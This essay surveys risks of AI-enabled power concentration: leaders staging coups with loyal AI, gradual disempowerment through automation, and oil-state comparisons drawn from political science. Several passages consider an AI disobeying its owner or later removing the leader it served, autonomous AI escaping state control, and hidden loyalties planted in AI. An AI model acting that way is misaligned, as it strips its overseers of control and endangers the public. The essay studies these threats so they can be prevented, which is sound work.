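Legislators, judges, generals and wealthy investors would all have reason to oppose an AI-enabled takeover that threatened their own power, and 80,000 Hours considers this one of the main reasons for hope. But they would have to recognise the danger in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a century of technological progress in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Courts and parliaments would struggle to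 keep up even if nobody hid anything. Resistance can also create new dangers, because people who think a rival is about to seize power may try to seize it first.

Another objection is that the AI might not obey its owner. A president who suspected this would be foolish to give the AI an army. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan suggested that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and might not risk even a 5% chance that the AI would take over instead. Davidson replied that the company might already have judged the AI safe enough to sell, and that training it to be loyal to the company's leader need not make it more likely to betray that leader. He conceded that a plotter would have to spread the AI faster and further than planned, and that real doubts about its obedience would discourage this. The objection is weaker if the leader wrongly trusts the AI, because the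 coup could then succeed, though the AI might later remove the leader as well.

AI might also weaken autocrats. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will escape the control of authoritarian and democratic states alike, because laws and sanctions can't influence software that isn't a legal person. A government that builds AI into its basic functions would then give power to something it can't control. But Veitch gives no example of an autocrat losing control in this way, and a state can still arrest the people who run an AI system or seize its computers. The argument is more convincing for systems that a government can't do without. An autocrat who replaced disloyal officials with foreign AI might depend on its supplier as heavily as Ukraine's army depends on Starlink.

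Designers could also build AI to refuse some orders. Davidson and colleagues want AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should respond to courts and legislation, and that judges or a legal review panel might control an off switch. Such rules would resemble a soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows how hard it would be to agree on them, since officials feared that a model might refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation. Whoever writes the rules for refusal also gains power, so a private company shouldn't write them alone.

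### Would concentration do any good?

Concentrating power could reduce some other risks. According to 80,000 Hours, a sole developer would not have to neglect safety to keep up with competitors, a single dominant country would have no equals to fight, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. But the contest to become that sole developer or dominant country could be extremely dangerous. Regulation and international agreements might reduce the same risks without anyone winning it.

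80,000 Hours rightly finds the hope of a benevolent ruler an unconvincing reason to accept concentrated power. A completely secure ruler might be less brutal, because dictators often repress people to stay in power. AI could also create enough wealth to make generosity cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of its output would give everyone today's average income. But nobody could make the ruler pay it, so people would depend on the goodwill of someone who might have been especially willing to seize power.

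### Presidents and chief executives

Heads of state and company leaders would start with different advantages.

| | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | Must buy it or take control of it | Already has it |
| Armed force | Commands the army | Has none |
| Loyal AI | Can demand it openly | Would have to hide its loyalty |
| Main obstacles | Courts, legislators, voters and the army | The government, rival companies, staff and customers |

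Davidson thinks the need for secrecy makes a corporate coup technically harder. A company would have to deceive its customers, auditors and most of its own staff, perhaps for years, and a new testing method could expose the deception at any time. The army would also use hundreds of different systems, which human engineers and other companies' AI might check. A president could act openly and claim that each step was lawful, as leaders do in executive aggrandizement. Davidson considers autocracies especially vulnerable because their rulers have already removed many of the obstacles.

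There are few historical examples of companies seizing power for themselves in a strong state. American fruit companies supported coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had staged its own. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to use their weapons, and governments have bought from several manufacturers. AI could remove both protections if it operated the weapons and one company supplied all the AI.

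In his January essay, Amodei ranked the actors that worried him: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He wrote that companies control the models and may influence millions of users, but that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has an interest in this ranking, and he acknowledged that the subject was awkward. His reasons are still sound, and they agree with Davidson's. In June he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and he cited the East India Company as a warning about companies.

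Measures against one kind of leader can help the other. Stronger government oversight would make it harder for a company's leader to seize power, but it could give officials access to the capabilities to do so themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless they must to reduce other risks. A president who took over the leading AI company to prevent a corporate coup would control both the best AI and the army.

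## Can power concentrate without anyone seizing it?

People could lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through ordinary decisions, such as a company replacing its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. Each decision might be lawful and sensible, but together they could leave most people with little influence over the economy, culture or government they live under.

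### What keeps institutions serving people

The argument begins with the observation that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying to, because all three need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

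Companies supply coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because someone needs their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received around 60% of output for over a century. If AI did the same work more cheaply, workers would earn less and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. A company that refused to automate would lose business to companies that automated. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make human workers even less competitive.

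Culture depends on people to invent ideas and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread, but an ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that created ideas and spread them among themselves would remove that limit. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged them to provide public education and extend political rights. A state that used machines as police and collected its taxes from AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

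A government could respond by taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who used to support the government with their taxes would now depend on it for money, so it would gain leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Companies that had grown rich from automation could also spend some of their money to influence laws and public opinion.

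People might be materially comfortable throughout. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford necessities.

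Most of this argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms whose strength has rarely been measured. The claim about states is the easiest to test because some governments already fund themselves with money that doesn't come from their people's work.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare governments funded by AI with governments funded by oil. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, since educated workers earn more. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, gains much less from doing so.

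AI that could do almost any job would resemble oil in that it would take a lot of capital to develop, a few organisations would control it, and it would produce income without many workers. Drago and Laine expect its effects to be worse. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its economy because the world is approaching peak oil production, but AI will not run out. Oil states also still need people in their armies and ministries, and AI could do those jobs. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by noting that somebody still has to pay for the school.

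Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue and 30% of Norway's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards figures like these as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But the revenue share alone predicts very little. Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same extent, yet Norway is one of the world's richest countries, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

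Autocracies with similar oil income also differ in how well they provide for their people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to weaken people's ability to make such threats.

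### What the evidence on oil shows

The political scientist Michael Ross wrote one of the most cited studies of the subject, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). In a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), he found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy. For countries that were already democratic, the results were mixed.

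The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler cut taxes and buy support, and that people who pay less tax demand less from their government. Ross cites an experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that supports the second claim. Villagers monitored public officials more closely after a "taxation" treatment, but not after a "windfall" treatment.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea that natural resources promote autocracy, using data going back to 1800. They compared countries with themselves over time, because some lasting feature of a country might make it both autocratic and dependent on oil. They found the predicted pattern in only eight of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources. In 19, democracy tended to rise with resource income.

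Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that oil countries had become slightly more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had become much more so. Comparing oil countries only with their own past misses this difference. They also found that the curse began around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate, but afterwards countries without oil did so more than twice as often.

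Andersen and Ross think the cause was a wave of nationalisations. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. According to one study they cite, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They acknowledge that they can't prove this explanation. They estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores within the autocracies it affects, although they believe their model understates its influence.

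Researchers still disagree about whether there is a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They find no evidence of one when they correct for survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only cases that lasted. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The safest conclusion is that oil money helps autocrats who are already in power, but it is much less clear that it turns democracies into autocracies.

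### Norway and Brazil

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, when it found oil. Its public fund, which invests the proceeds, was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per person. *Oil discoveries and democracy*, a paper by Masi and Ricciuti that they cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is encouraging for rich democracies that expect a lot of revenue from AI. But it still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its example doesn't show what happens when a democracy stops needing its taxpayers.

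Brazil provides a cleaner test of whether the political effect of oil money depends on institutions. A formula based on location, population and oil prices sets coastal towns' royalties from offshore oil, so mayors can't influence the amount. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, followed 939 municipalities through four elections. They used the amount of local tax a municipality collected before the boom as a proxy for the strength of its institutions. Where tax collection was one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased a mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points. Where it was one standard deviation above average, royalties had no detectable effect on re-election.

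The result concerns mayors' re-election, a far smaller matter than the survival of a democracy, but it suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can limit the damage. Bhavnani and colleagues use taxes to measure these institutions, and it is unclear how long the institutions would last if AI later eroded those taxes.

### Which parts of the oil comparison carry over

If Andersen and Ross are right, a windfall strengthens autocrats only when the government gets hold of it. AI companies are mostly privately owned, so their profits go first to shareholders, much as oil profits went to foreign companies before the 1970s. A government would have to tax AI companies heavily or take them over before its finances resembled those of a modern oil state. Listed companies also publish accounts, so a ruler would find it harder to hide their money than a national oil company's.

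AI may not produce such easy profits. Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors whose models are almost as good. Strong competition could pass most of the gains to customers. A government would then have less to collect from AI companies, and workers would still not get their lost wages back.

This is also why AI could be worse than oil. An oil discovery gives a government another source of income but leaves most people's work as valuable as before. AI that replaced workers would reduce their incomes and bargaining power even if the government received no money from it.

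### A government that stops taxing wages

Suppose a country has ten million workers and its government raises $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. AI then takes over most of the work, and four AI companies of equal size become the main taxpayers. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on the four AI companies | $10 billion | $80 billion |
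| Other taxes | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Tax lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Tax lost if one AI company leaves | $2.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax gained if better schools raise wages by 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion |

Workers as a group lose most of their leverage. If the better schools cost $5 billion a year, they would pay for themselves before the change but cost the government a net $4 billion a year afterward. The government could still afford them, since its revenue is the same, but it would no longer have a financial reason to build them. Each AI company gains leverage if its threat to leave is believable. The threat would be weak if the company's customers were in the country and the government taxed its sales there.

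Other people's positions hardly change. A single worker paid $8,000 of the original $100 billion and could never have bargained with the government alone. Pensioners and children paid no tax on wages in either case, and every adult citizen still has one vote.

Breaking up the AI companies would help the government but not the workers. If there were 400 equal companies instead of four, losing one would cost only $200 million, so none could dictate terms. A strike by a tenth of the workers would still cost only $1 billion. Market concentration and the loss of dependence on workers are therefore separate problems, and competition law deals only with the first.

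The example also assumes that the AI companies pay their taxes in the country where people lost their jobs, but most countries have no frontier developer. If all four companies paid their taxes abroad, this government's revenue would fall to $20 billion. The country would then resemble one whose main industry had closed more than it would resemble Saudi Arabia.

### Looking for a dictator who isn't there

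Calling this process a dictatorship would lead people to look for secret plans, loyal appointees and a leader who meant to take control. They might find none of these even though the workers had lost most of their leverage. Replacing all four chief executives would not change any figure in the table, and neither would testing the companies' AI for hidden loyalties, although such testing is a good precaution against a coup. In Dahl's terms, the workers have less power over the government because their actions now change its behaviour less, which can happen without anyone intending it.

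People can be responsible for a concentration of power that nobody plotted. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a financial interest in resisting some regulation. Legislators who foresee the change and do nothing are also making a choice.

Oil strengthened autocrats who were already in office and used the money to stay there. This evidence supports the claim that abuse is easier when a government doesn't depend on its people, but it is weak evidence that such independence would disempower people without a ruler exploiting it.

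### Votes, shares and ways back

Voters would keep their legal power, so politicians who want to win elections would still have a reason to please them. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich democracies. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and whom the state still needs, so they are an imperfect guide to a country in which hardly anyone works. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that elections could survive but give voters less influence, because politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A government that didn't need its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights.

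Spreading ownership of AI companies could replace some of the lost wages. Shares would give people more independence than state payments, because shareholders have a legal claim to part of the profits, while a government can cut a benefit in its next budget. That independence would last only while courts protected people's property and people didn't sell their shares to a few rich buyers. Drago and Laine warn that competition between countries would discourage generous state payments, since a country that taxed its AI companies to fund them could fall behind the others.

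AI companies still depend on information that journalists, researchers and artists produce, but each of these people has little bargaining power because information is so easy to copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that they negotiate as a group over payment and use, with governments clarifying that competition law allows it. Compared with a cash payment, this more directly addresses the cause that Kulveit and colleagues identify. But it would stop working if developers could train AI systems without new human work, and it would do little for a warehouse worker whose job produces no information worth licensing.

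Another objection is that even a severe loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how people would lose every realistic way to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that the economy, culture and the state would each weaken people's ability to repair the others, but this is the least tested part of their argument. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, more cautiously treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious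 outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of national output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Those figures would measure how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. A more direct measure of whether they could is the time an institution would need to replace an AI system or do the work without it. Few institutions have had to estimate that time, but the US Department of War did when it set a deadline for removing Claude.
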